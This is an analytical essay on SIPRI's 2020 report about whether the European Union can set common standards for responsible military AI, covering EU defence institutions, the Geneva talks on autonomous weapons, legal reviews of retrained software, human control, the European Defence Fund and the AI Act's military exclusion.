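# SIPRI's 2020 report on whether the European Union can lead on responsible military AI

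## The European Union and military AI before the report

*Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* is a report by Vincent Boulanin, Netta Goussac, Laura Bruun and Luke Richards, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in November 2020. They concluded that the European Union (EU) and its member states would gain politically, strategically and economically from common standards for the responsible military use of AI, by which they meant use that is lawful, ethically acceptable and technically safe. They thought earlier European work, much of it on civilian AI, had laid the groundwork. They also expected the process to be difficult, because the EU has limited powers over defence and its member states guard theirs.

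Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose. Much of it has no role in firing weapons, such as software that predicts when an aircraft part will fail, sorts drone footage or runs a training simulation. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are a small part of military AI, but for most of the 2010s they received nearly all of the political attention Europe gave the field.

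### Who decides on defence

Defence in the EU is the responsibility of the member states. Their ministers coordinate foreign and defence policy in the Council of the EU, where a common position needs unanimity, so a single government can block it, as Badell and Schmitt (2022) point out in *Contested views?*, their study of European positions on autonomous weapons. Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each. The chair, known as the presidency, has some influence over the agenda but cannot overrule other governments. The High Representative, roughly the EU's foreign minister, heads its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS). The EEAS delegation at the UN in Geneva can speak on autonomous weapons only where all the governments agree.

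The European Commission, the EU's executive, commands no troops but can fund defence work. In June 2018 it proposed the European Defence Fund, a budget programme for joint defence research and development. A project qualifies only if it has at least three participants from three member states. The Commission asked for €13 billion over 2021–2027, but the Council and Parliament settled on just under €8 billion, according to the European Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation establishing the European Defence Fund*. The regulation entered into force on 12 May 2021, with effect backdated to 1 January, so Boulanin and colleagues were slightly early in calling the fund "newly established" in November 2020.

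Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, can pass non-binding resolutions on foreign and defence policy. It had more power over the Defence Fund, which needed a law and a budget, because the Council could not act without it.

The governments run two further arrangements, the European Defence Agency and permanent structured cooperation (PESCO). They created the agency in 2004 to coordinate military capabilities and defence research, and their defence ministers make up its steering board. The agency had worked on a shared view of AI since 2016. It had produced a common definition and glossary and a list of useful applications, and it was due to present an action plan to ministers in December 2020. None of this was public when Boulanin and colleagues wrote the SIPRI report. Under PESCO, participating states take on binding commitments and run joint defence projects. Boulanin and colleagues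 date its activation to 2016, but the Council established it by Decision 2017/2315 of 11 December 2017. The error does not affect their argument, and may come from confusion with the EU's Global Strategy, a foreign policy programme with a large defence component that was published in 2016.

### The law of armed conflict and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main sources are the 1949 Geneva Conventions and their later protocols, and every EU member state is a party to the conventions and the first two protocols. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid causing civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage, and take precautions to spare civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a state to check, well before any battle, whether it could lawfully use a new weapon,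 means or method of warfare. These rules apply to AI although none of them mentions it, and the dispute is over whether they are sufficient.

States have pursued that dispute mainly in Geneva, under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2013 France, supported by the EU delegation, suggested moving the subject there from the UN Human Rights Council. Three informal meetings of experts followed between 2014 and 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts has led the discussions since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a few reluctant states can delay an agreement.

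By August 2018 there were two concrete proposals, described in *Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck 2018). Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted to negotiate a treaty that would guarantee meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. France and Germany preferred a non-binding political declaration of principles. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States thought any concrete measure was premature. EU members were thus divided from early on, and they remained so. A year later, *Convergence?* (Kayser and Beck 2019) listed the Netherlands and Poland among the states that considered existing law sufficient.

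In 2018 the group agreed on ten guiding principles, which SIPRI's 2020 yearbook described as the starting point for the following year's talks. States added an eleventh in 2019, on the interaction between humans and machines. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions on their use, and states should carry out legal reviews of new weapons. Boulanin and colleagues treated the principles as a record of where states converge. Kayser and Beck were much less impressed. They saw little more than a restatement of existing law, and correctly noted that the phrase "human control", which most states favoured, does not appear. Their impatience is unsurprising, since they write for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for a treaty.

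The EEAS's *EU Statement* (2019), which the EU delegation delivered in Geneva on 26 March on behalf of all member states, shows what they could agree on. The delegation said that humans must make the decisions on the use of lethal force, and that commanders should understand how a system works and keep responsibility for deploying it. The statement did not call for a treaty, and could hardly have done so when Austria supported one and Poland opposed it.

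### From a call for a ban to principles for military AI

The European Parliament passed its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* on 12 September 2018 by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Members urged EU governments and the High Representative to work towards negotiations on a legally binding ban on weapons without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets. They also wanted a common EU position before the Geneva meeting that November.

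Parliament had first called for a ban in 2014, according to PAX's *European parliament for killer robot ban*, and Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* records another call in July 2018. Some in the large majority still had doubts. The centre-right EPP group had worried in its own draft, a *Motion for a resolution* (2018), about giving up battlefield advantages if other powers declined to follow similar rules, but it then co-sponsored the joint text.

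Federica Mogherini, the High Representative at the time, intended to raise the issue with the defence ministers, according to the EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, but no common position followed. Boulanin and colleagues judged that the resolution had little effect on how governments behaved in Geneva, and Badell and Schmitt reached the same view from documents and seven interviews with diplomats and officials. Seven interviews is a small number, but the order of events supports this view, since Austria had joined the call for a ban in April 2018, and France and Germany had made their own proposal before Parliament voted. Badell and Schmitt also found that some governments resisted a common EU line because they did not want the EU involved in national security, while others resisted it because they wanted a ban and feared that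 an EU label would put off partners in other regions.

Parliament did better where it had a vote that counted. On the night of 19 to 20 February 2019, its negotiators reached a partial deal on the Defence Fund with Romania, which then held the Council presidency, as Agence Europe reported. The deal barred the fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage human targets, according to the European Parliament's *European Defence Fund 2021–2027*. The Green group claimed credit for the exclusion in a press release, *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry*, but called the overall deal a scandal because, it said, the fund could still finance nuclear weapons. As Badell and Schmitt note, the exclusion covers only EU money, so governments remain free to develop such weapons from their own budgets.

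The debate had been about one kind of weapon until 17 May 2019, when Finland, Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands widened it with a discussion paper, *Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Boulanin and colleagues place this paper under Finland's Council presidency, but Romania held the presidency until Finland took over on 1 July. In *Digitalising Defence*, a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies, Fiott (2020) stresses the five governments' concern that forces able to harness computing, AI and data are likely to have the advantage, and that Europe's might not be among them. Boulanin and colleagues focus instead on the ethical questions that the five raised with other member states. The two concerns are compatible, and the SIPRI report later drew on both.

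In December 2019 Ulrike Franke, an analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, sharply criticised European governments' approach to military AI in *Not smart enough*. At least eight of the then 28 member states had published national AI strategies and at least nine more were writing one, but many of these documents left out the military. Franke wrote that officials seemed uncomfortable with the subject, except when it came to limiting "killer robots". France and Germany were at opposite ends of the range of views. France treated AI as part of geopolitical competition and showed clear interest in its military use, while Germany saw it as an economic and social matter. Franke warned that a failure to coordinate could damage PESCO and the Defence Fund, under which the two countries would have to build things together.

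Figures that SIPRI collected a year later support Franke's assessment. An expert at its workshop, citing the European Defence Agency, said that only three member states had produced a strategy on military AI. Only France had published one, in September 2019.

For civilian AI, by contrast, the Commission formed the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, which published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. The group asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, with robustness including technical safety. It named autonomous weapons as a concern but wrote the guidelines with civilian uses in mind. The Commission built on the group's work in a white paper of 19 February 2020, the first step towards the AI Act of 2024. Fiott observed at the time that the white paper and the related digital strategy papers hardly mentioned defence. This was because the Commission can regulate products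 on the EU's internal market, while national governments are responsible for military use.

On 24 February 2020, five days after the white paper, the US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for its own AI. It required its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable meant, among other things, that people could disengage or deactivate a system that behaved in unintended ways. Adopting such principles is easier than checking compliance with them, but the Pentagon's stated position on military AI was now public. Europe had no published counterpart apart from the general principles in the French strategy. Boulanin and colleagues presented American openness as an example for EU governments to follow.

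### How the authors made the report

The German Federal Foreign Office paid for the report. Germany held the Council presidency in the second half of 2020 and was running an initiative on "Rethinking Arms Control", and SIPRI wrote the report as a resource for both. It was also meant for officials in the EU and its member states who deal with military capabilities, arms control or technology.

Boulanin, a political scientist, led SIPRI's research on emerging military technology. In a 2016 paper for the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, a network of think tanks, he had found that the EU had no clear stance on autonomous weapons because its members lacked a common view. Goussac, an international lawyer, had spent six years at the International Committee of the Red Cross and had taken part in the Geneva expert group since 2017. Bruun and Richards were research assistants. Boulanin and Richards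 also contributed to another, similarly titled SIPRI report published the same month, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (2020), which deals with academia and the private sector.

The four authors used desk research, background interviews and an online workshop on 8 and 9 September 2020. Participants included scholars and practitioners from the EU, NATO and the UN disarmament office. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. An anonymous reviewer and several SIPRI colleagues commented on the draft, and the report appeared about two months after the workshop.

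This is a sensible way to find out which EU bodies could discuss military AI, what governments have said in public, and what informed officials consider feasible. People speak more freely when nobody will quote them by name, and some would not speak about defence otherwise. But an outsider cannot check what they said, and the report does not state how many people were interviewed or how they were chosen. Several of its more interesting claims come from unnamed experts at the workshop, such as that the Defence Agency's AI projects had dealt with legal and ethical issues, or that defence ministers agreed on keeping humans in control of AI-enabled systems. The agency's documents are closed to the public, so readers have to take the speaker's word. Badell and Schmitt also relied on anonymous officials, but they numbered their seven interviews and marked which claims came from which, so readers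 can at least see how much depends on a single person.

A workshop also cannot establish how far 27 governments agree, and it is a poor way to test a prediction, such as the claim that common standards would give the EU more weight with Washington and Beijing. The report supports that claim by reasoning, and people who attend an event on the EU's role in governing military AI are perhaps more likely than most to think that it should have one. The German funding raises a similar but milder worry. During its presidency, Germany wanted the EU to be active on new weapons technology, according to one of Badell and Schmitt's interviewees, and the report's main conclusion suited that wish. The report states that the views are the authors' own, and it is frank about the obstacles, so there is no particular reason to think that it was written to suit its funder.

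## The report's argument and its three lines of work

Boulanin and colleagues accepted that it is fair to ask why military AI should be raised at the EU level, since the EU has little power over armaments. They gave a political, a strategic and an economic reason for doing so, and proposed that experts from the member states work on law, ethics and technical safety.

### Why the EU should have a common position

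The political reason starts from American and Chinese dominance. Both countries had spent a decade or more working out how AI could give them a military advantage, and Boulanin and colleagues feared that European governments would adopt American and Chinese ideas for lack of their own. Worse, the two countries' fear of what the other might have could push them both towards uses of AI that Europeans consider unacceptable, and the EU might then reconsider its own demand for human control.

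A government might give up human control under military pressure, because a force that waits for a person before firing may lose to one that does not. *The Integration Of AI-Empowered Autonomous Weapon Systems In European Defence* describes the EU's commitment to human dignity and the rule of law as a possible operational constraint that Russia, China and North Korea do not share and may try to exploit. A common EU position would not remove that disadvantage, but it could make a retreat from human control slower and more visible, because a government would have to depart from a standard it had agreed with 26 others. This is arguably the better half of the political reason for a common position, since it does not depend on persuading the United States or China.

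Boulanin and colleagues thought that further discussion among Europeans could make the EU's position in international talks more coherent, and "hence robust and influential". They did not justify the step from coherence to robustness and influence. Their evidence was that a few member states had championed proposals in Geneva, and that this might not be enough to influence the United States or China. That is a reason to doubt that a few governments can succeed alone, but it does not show that all 27 would do better. France and Germany, the two largest member states, were already among those few, and in a forum that works by consensus, a determined opponent can block a large coalition as easily as a small one.

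Seeking a common position may also limit the EU's influence. EU governments need unanimity, so the positions they can all support tend to be mild, like their 2019 statement in Geneva, and a mild position gives other powers little to respond to. *The EU and military AI governance* (2024), a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), describes a multilateral system that has been eroding for two decades, which would make global rules on military AI hard to achieve even if the Europeans were united.

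Foreign companies that want to sell civilian products in the EU must follow its rules, which gives the EU leverage over them. The AI Act excludes military systems, so the EU lacks that leverage over military AI. European armed forces could still write common standards into their contracts, which would give the 27 buyers more bargaining power than if each made different demands. But they would often be bargaining with companies they cannot easily replace. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), points out that even Europe's flagship programmes rely heavily on American cloud infrastructure and algorithms, and doubts how far Europeans can enforce their own standards of human control on such technology.

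The strategic reason is partly about "strategic autonomy", roughly the ability to act without depending on others. Boulanin and colleagues call the concept vague and contested, and claim only that a common position on military AI "could feed into" the debate about it. Their argument about interoperability, the ability of different armed forces to work together, is stronger. If one army lets software pass a target straight to a gun while its neighbour requires an officer to confirm each target, the two may be unable to fight as one force even if their networks are connected.

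The economic reason is that no member state can match American or Chinese investment alone. Military spending in 2019 was $732 billion in the United States and $261 billion in China. The software figures support this argument less strongly, because the EU is close to China, though both are far behind the United States. In 2018 the leading software and computer service firms spent $77.4 billion on research and development in the United States, $11.8 billion in China and $10.1 billion in the EU. China was well ahead of the EU in venture capital and private equity. Taken together, EU members are the world's third-largest defence spender, according to the Lieber Institute article, but their spending is divided among 27 national budgets.

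Joint projects are the usual remedy. Boulanin and colleagues cite the Future Combat Air System, a fighter aircraft that France, Germany and Spain are developing together to fly with a group of largely autonomous drones. Before building the drones, the partners should find out whether they disagree about what the drones may do without a person's approval.

This is a good argument for shared standards, though it is less clear why they should be EU standards. The Future Combat Air System needs agreement among only three governments. Italy is developing a different fighter with Britain and Japan, which are outside the EU, so an EU standard would bind only Italy. The case for EU-wide standards is that the partners change from project to project. Settling the rules once should take less work than negotiating them for every system, and Boulanin and colleagues expected EU guidelines to prevent contradictions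 between projects.

### Legal reviews of software that changes

All 27 member states have the same legal obligation to review new weapons under Article 36. But each state conducts its own reviews, no international body checks them, and EU members have no agreed method. The reviewer generally establishes what a weapon does, mainly through testing, and decides whether the armed forces could use it lawfully in some or all of the circumstances they expect.

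All 27 member states have a duty to review weapons, but only 11 appeared to have a formal process for doing so when Boulanin and colleagues surveyed them in 2020, and only five had published detailed information about it. The report classed the other 16 as "unknown or unconfirmed". Some of these may still review weapons, either case by case or under a procedure they keep secret. The report does not explain how the survey was done or how many governments replied.

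Boulanin and colleagues therefore wanted governments to share their methods, help those without a process to set one up, and bring in people from industry and universities who understand how AI systems behave. They also proposed separate discussions on how humanitarian law applies to military AI, which they expected to be easier among 27 states than among the 125 parties to the conventional weapons convention. The smaller group would no doubt make discussion easier, partly because it would exclude the governments that disagree most.

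A hypothetical case shows why the experts would have much to discuss. Three member states jointly build software that finds armoured vehicles in drone footage and marks them on an operator's screen. Each state reviews the software, approves it and puts it into service. A year later, the manufacturer retrains it on images from a new theatre of war and sends out an update.

States must review weapons that they modify after acquiring them, but nobody has settled which software changes count, so it is unclear whether the update needs a new review. One partner may treat the retraining as maintenance while another treats it as a new weapon, leaving the three partners with identical software that has different legal status. If every change counts, the reviews may never end. Systems that keep learning after activation are even harder to review, because a review could be out of date as soon as someone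 switches the system on.

The reviewer must also predict how the software will behave in places where nobody has tested it. American experience in Ukraine suggests this is difficult. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to find objects in drone footage, and trained its early algorithms largely on video from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. According to a review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), an earlier success rate of 70% in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle.

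These numbers are rough. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of the book, notes that Maven has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years, so Manson relied on hundreds of interviews. It is also unclear whether the scores from Afghanistan and Ukraine measure the same thing. But it is hard to attribute such a large fall to a difference in measurement, and Manson blames unfamiliar surroundings and targets, a problem the SIPRI report had warned about in general terms.

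The Americans responded by retraining the algorithms. They gathered new satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers produce better versions. In some cases this happened overnight, according to Bateman and Manson (2026) in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. Scores began to recover. Kraus writes that by May 2022, US forces were frequently passing the locations of possible targets to the Ukrainians.

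If the software were retrained overnight, the lawyers in the hypothetical case would have to choose between delaying the update for a long review, which would leave operators with software that hardly works in the new theatre, and allowing the use of a version nobody has checked. A reasonable compromise might be to review the retraining procedure in advance and set tests that every new version must pass. A full review would then be needed only when a version fails or the forces want to use it for something else. The purchase contract would have to provide for this. In a SIPRI report of February 2026, Goussac and Boulanin approached the subject from the buyer's side and recommended that governments publish clear expectations for suppliers of military AI.

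The partners would still have to agree on what the tests should measure. Boulanin and colleagues say a reviewer must be satisfied that a commander relying on AI can still make the judgements the law requires, such as whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. A single accuracy score cannot establish that. If the software misses a tank, the army loses an opportunity, but if it marks a tractor as a tank, somebody may fire on a farmer. Retraining could improve the overall score and still produce more false detections like this. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. The danger from such errors depends a great deal on the people who check the detections.

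### What five governments meant by human control

Boulanin and colleagues put human agency at the centre of their proposed work on ethics. They mentioned other concerns, including how developers obtain their data and whether reducing the world to data points is dehumanising, but thought many of these raised the same question of what people must still decide for themselves. They believed EU governments already agreed on the basic principle, and quoted five of them.

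Germany's minimum requirement was that no weapon's algorithms may create a risk of "overriding a human de-activation command". The Netherlands said that a lethal autonomous weapon may "only be deployed under Meaningful Human Control". France wanted enough interaction between people and machines to keep future weapons lawful and "under human command". Estonia asked for enough control to ensure that a weapon operates consistently with international law, and added that the kind of control would depend on the weapon and its surroundings. Finland saw the core question as how to guarantee "an appropriate level of human involvement", both when forces use a system and throughout its life.

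All five want people to keep some control, but their positions leave a lot of room to disagree about how much and why. Estonia treats control as a way to comply with the law, so a machine that could reliably comply on its own might need very little of it. Germany's rule about deactivation applies no matter how well the machine works. How much control the Dutch formula requires depends entirely on what "meaningful" means, though it sounds the most demanding.

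Some of these governments showed more practical agreement in the papers they sent to the Geneva talks in 2020. France, Germany and Finland all wanted limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate, and in some cases on the types of target. France also thought a commander should be able to communicate with the weapon and deactivate it, if feasible. The feasibility condition could matter a lot in a war where the enemy jams radio links.

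The five governments are hardly representative of the EU, because they had already shown that they were interested in the subject and willing to work together on it by writing the 2019 discussion paper on AI in defence. Their statements are little evidence of the views of governments as far apart as Austria's and Poland's. Six years later, according to the Lieber Institute article, countries still agreed on the principle but differed in practice. The article lists the Netherlands among the countries that prefer a flexible approach based on context and existing law, so the firm Dutch wording of 2020 was a poor guide to how strict a rule the Dutch would support.

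None of the five statements deals well with the retrained target-finder. The target-finder is not an autonomous weapon, because an operator decides whether to fire, so the Dutch sentence does not apply to it and the German one is easy to satisfy. Finland's interest in the whole life of a system fits better, because the decision to retrain the software affects every later detection. Estonia's formula also helps, because an update changes the system's characteristics and so, perhaps, how much checking it needs.

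An operator with the formal power to decide may have little control in practice. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that people had been present at six points in the US military's targeting cycle. Maven's software replaced them at three of those points and left them in a supervisory role at another, although a human still made the final decision to strike. One officer quoted by Kraus described quickly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An operator who has watched the updated target-finder get everything right all morning may well do the same. Besides requiring an operator to be present, a useful European standard would need to cover how long the operator has to decide and what other information is available.

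Governments had written their proposals on human control with autonomous weapons in mind, and these did not cover mission planning, logistics or recruitment, where armed forces also use AI. To fill the gap, Boulanin and colleagues suggested starting from the civilian guidelines of the European Commission's expert group.

### Whether civilian safety rules suit war

The civilian guidelines were also the starting point for the work on technical safety. Boulanin and colleagues thought safety was at least as important for armed forces as for civilians, because an enemy will attack military systems and look for their weaknesses. This applies even to systems far from the fighting, such as logistics software.

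In the hypothetical case, retraining gives the enemy another way to interfere. If the manufacturer uses new images from the battlefield, the enemy can place decoys there to influence what the software learns. The enemy can also study which vehicles the drones overlook and disguise others to match. Civilian developers face fraud and hacking, but seldom an opponent with an army's resources who wants the product to fail.

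Boulanin and colleagues warn that, even without enemy interference, a biased surveillance system could lead a commander to select the wrong type of target or concentrate too heavily on one type. If most of the new training images show tanks on a single stretch of road, the updated software may become too likely to identify objects on roads as tanks. The operator might never find out why, because systems based on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, are opaque. People can see the inputs and outputs but have trouble explaining how one led to the other. This makes the system hard to predict and to investigate after a mistake, especially if nobody recorded which version was running.

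Good testing would catch some of these faults, but armed forces often lack the data for it. The US Air Force believed that one of its targeting algorithms had a success rate of about 90%, when it was nearer 25%, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The same article notes that a self-driving car company can easily photograph pedestrians and streetlights from many angles, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get. Developers increasingly use artificial images instead, but these help only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

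The Commission's 2020 white paper set out seven principles for civilian AI, some of which suit military use better than others. Human oversight, technical robustness and accountability clearly make sense for armed forces. Privacy is harder to apply, since an army cannot realistically ask for an enemy's consent before surveilling it. Societal wellbeing is an odd criterion for a weapon, and humanitarian law already has rules on how much harm is acceptable. Transparency needs the most rethinking. Operators, legal reviewers and investigators should know where a system fails, but publishing that information would help an enemy defeat it.

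Boulanin and colleagues considered the guidelines' recommendations on high-risk applications particularly relevant, but said they might need adapting and wanted national experts to work out how. Romansky (2025), an analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, later took a similar view of the AI Act, arguing that international efforts on military AI could draw on its structured approach and that the EU should harmonise its civilian and military rules. The practical case for adapting civilian rules is fairly strong, because much of the technology is the same and a company that supplies both markets would rather not keep two sets of records. The three partners in the hypothetical case could follow civilian practice in much of their method, such as documenting the training data and testing each version before release. But they would have to write their own tests, covering jamming, decoys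 and snow, and would probably want to keep the results secret.

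## What EU institutions and governments did with the proposals

Boulanin and colleagues ended their report with proposals for the member states and four EU bodies. Many of these were to expand existing work or to do it in public. This makes the report's influence hard to measure, because a body that later did what SIPRI proposed may only have been following its own plans.

| Addressee | Request in the 2020 report | Already in place by November 2020 |
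|---|---|---|
| Member states | Publish military AI strategies, or at least summaries; let the Defence Agency publish what ministers had agreed; have it set up an expert group on adapting the civilian guidelines | One public strategy, from France, and two unpublished ones |
| Defence Agency | Bring academics, think tanks and civil society into its talks with industry | Regular contact with industry, and four years of internal work on AI |
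| Council of the EU | Hold special meetings on humanitarian law, on ethics and safety, and on human control | Working groups that met regularly but had many other subjects to cover |
| European Commission | Use the Defence Fund for research on ethical design, explainability, testing and data pooling | A 2020 technical report on explainability from its Joint Research Centre |
| European Parliament | Debate the opportunities and risks of military AI in public | A special committee on AI whose mandate covered military uses, and a draft resolution |

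### Governments, the Defence Agency and the Council

Governments could have met the request for openness with little effort by posting summaries of what they already had. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, February 2026) names four countries with national principles for responsible military AI: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan. France is the only EU member among them, and it had already set out general principles in its 2019 strategy. Goussac and Boulanin do not present the list as complete, and it covers principles rather than strategies, so other EU governments may well have published documents that it leaves out. But both had co-written the 2020 report, which asked 27 governments for more openness, so they would probably have mentioned a striking new European example.

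Governments may also have felt less need for EU principles because NATO included principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy. Twenty-three of the 27 EU members now belong to NATO.

Progress on legal reviews is harder to track because the 2020 survey listed 16 member states as unknown. If one of them announces a review procedure, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is new. Disclosing an existing procedure provides the openness Boulanin and colleagues wanted, but doesn't increase the number of weapons reviewed.

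The Defence Agency was due to give ministers its action plan on AI in December 2020, a month after the SIPRI report came out, so the report can have had little influence on it. The report is more likely to have influenced the agency's 2025 work on trustworthy AI in defence. Boulanin and colleagues had wanted an expert group to examine how civilian ideas of trustworthy AI apply to armed forces, and the agency's work covers a similar subject. However, the phrase "trustworthy AI" comes from the Commission's expert group, which published its guidelines in 2019, so the agency and SIPRI could easily have drawn similar ideas from the same document.

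The expert group proposed in 2020 would also have had more political weight than a technical study. Governments would have appointed its members, and defence ministers could have used its conclusions to set European safety standards. Work on trustworthiness does not commit governments to anything until ministers agree to it.

Boulanin and colleagues asked the Council for extra meetings because its regular ones cover too many subjects for delegates to go into detail. They proposed that the working party on public international law discuss humanitarian law and legal reviews, that a working group of the EU Military Committee discuss ethics and safety, and that the groups on disarmament and non-proliferation discuss human control. These groups meet behind closed doors, which was part of their appeal because governments could share sensitive information about how they review weapons. But it also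 means that useful discussions could have taken place without producing a public document.

### Parliament's resolution and its unclear limits

Within weeks of the SIPRI report, on 20 January 2021, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and international law by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Gilles Lebreton, the French member who drafted it, said that AI must remain a tool for assisting decisions and that operators "must be able to correct or disable it in case of unforeseen behaviour", according to Tigner's article for the defence publisher Janes, *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*. Members called for an EU strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. They also wanted to forbid making such weapons look human, so that nobody could mistake a robot for a person.

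Only 53% of those taking part voted for the 2021 text, although Tigner calls the vote overwhelming. The 2018 resolution that called for a ban got 83%. The two votes are not quite comparable, because the 2021 text also dealt with civilian uses of AI and its use by public authorities, so some members may have voted against it for reasons unrelated to weapons.

The resolution cannot have originated with the SIPRI report, because Parliament's foreign affairs committee had given its opinion on the draft in July 2020, and Boulanin and colleagues discussed that draft in their report. They also recommended that Parliament's new special committee on AI look at defence, although the committee's mandate already covered military applications.

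The European Parliament was less clear about what it wanted to ban. In its 2021 resolution, it called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but also insisted that, even with such a weapon, a person with meaningful control must choose each target and decide whether to attack it. If a human chooses every target, the weapon is not autonomous in the usual sense. Members may have wanted to ban every weapon that selects its own targets, or only those that nobody can properly supervise. Only the broader ban would stop a company from developing a drone that selects its own targets under proper human supervision.

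Parliament returned to human control in a workshop in July 2026, and Goussac advised it that year to clarify the limits of human control. This is the most direct link between the 2020 report and Parliament, though it rests on Goussac's expertise as a co-author rather than on any particular recommendation. Her advice was sound because Parliament had relied on the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2018, and by 2026 the phrase appeared in legislation that officials had to apply to real projects.

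### What the Defence Fund may pay for

The most important of these laws is the 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund. *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a policy note for the campaign group Article 36, describes it as the first legally binding EU act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The regulation includes an exclusion negotiated by Parliament, which bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of meaningful human control over strikes against humans.

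The SIPRI report did not influence this rule either, since the European Parliament (2019) adopted its position on the fund on 18 April 2019, 19 months before the report appeared.

The rule is narrower than it looks. On a literal reading, the fund could help to develop a drone that can attack by itself if it also has a mode in which an operator approves each strike, because such a drone offers the possibility of human control. This would hold whichever mode the army later used. The rule also covers only strikes against humans, which is hard to apply when people are in or near the target. A missile that homes in on a radar attacks an object, but a crew is often sitting next to it. It is also unclear whether a strike on a tank with people inside would count as a strike against humans.

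The regulation also allows the fund to pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. This exception seems reasonable, because a ship's gun may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is too little time for a person to approve each shot. Such a gun would probably fall outside the exclusion anyway, since it fires at missiles rather than people.

The limits on what the fund can support could become stricter without a new EU vote. According to a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, the eligibility of new defence products should follow developments in international law. If a treaty banned a type of autonomous weapon, the fund should therefore stop supporting it, even if a human could control it.

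How well the Commission enforces the rule is in dispute. ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups campaigning against the arms trade, complains that the fund's legal and ethical checks rely mainly on what applicants, mostly companies, report about themselves, and calls this "a box-ticking exercise". Several members of Parliament and the European Ombudsman have also expressed concern about a lack of transparency. ENAAT finds it suspicious that the Commission excluded no companies from the fund's 2021 call under the EU's general financial rules. That is weak evidence, because companies with something to hide may not have applied, and the financial rules are separate from the exclusion of autonomous weapons. The complaint about self-assessment is more serious, because a company has an interest in concluding that its own weapon leaves room for human control, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning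 if they never see it.

Boulanin and colleagues wanted the fund to refuse certain projects and also to pay for methods of considering ethics from a system's design to its use, ways to make military AI explainable and traceable, and a European framework for testing it. Any such projects would be weak evidence of the report's influence, because explainability was an established research subject by 2020 and armed forces have their own reasons to want it. A commander will hesitate to rely on unpredictable software.

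### Why the AI Act leaves out military systems

The Defence Fund's rule limits only what the EU pays for. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems sold or used in the EU, except those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, already excluded exclusively military systems.

The legislators gave their reasons in the act's preamble. Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and defence policy has its own chapter, which leaves most power with governments. The legislators also considered international law the more suitable framework for military AI, including AI used to apply lethal force.

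The argument from the treaties is strong, and governments would hardly have accepted civilian inspectors in their weapons programmes. The argument from international law is only partly convincing, because humanitarian law limits whom an army may attack and how but does not require manufacturers to document their training data or record how a system performed. The AI Act imposes such duties on high-risk civilian systems, but each government must decide whether to require them for military ones.

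The word "exclusively" causes much of the difficulty. If a company sells the same vehicle-recognition software to a road authority and an army, it must ensure that the software complies with the act, because the software also has a civilian purpose. The company's duties may be light if the civilian use is not high-risk. The army's military use remains outside the act. But if the army lends the software to the police to look for a stolen lorry, even for a day, the act applies to that use, and the police must ensure that it complies.

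The EU's AI Act applies according to a system's purpose rather than its technology. Armed forces that adopt civilian software benefit from the documentation required for civilian use only until someone retrains the software for war. No EU rule requires anyone to test the retrained version, although it is the more likely of the two to cause deaths. Legal reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions fill part of this gap.

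The AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk when a supermarket uses it. An army that uses similar software only to select soldiers could probably claim the Act's military exclusion, and no weapons lawyer would review it either, because it has nothing to do with fighting. Boulanin and colleagues did not ask for the AI Act to cover armed forces, but the expert group they proposed could have dealt with cases like this, and the exclusion made such a group more useful.

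### Responsible buying and faster rearmament

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave European governments a more urgent concern than common principles. By March 2026 the European Commission (2026) was arguing that success on the battlefield depended on developing, testing and deploying technology "in weeks or months rather than years".

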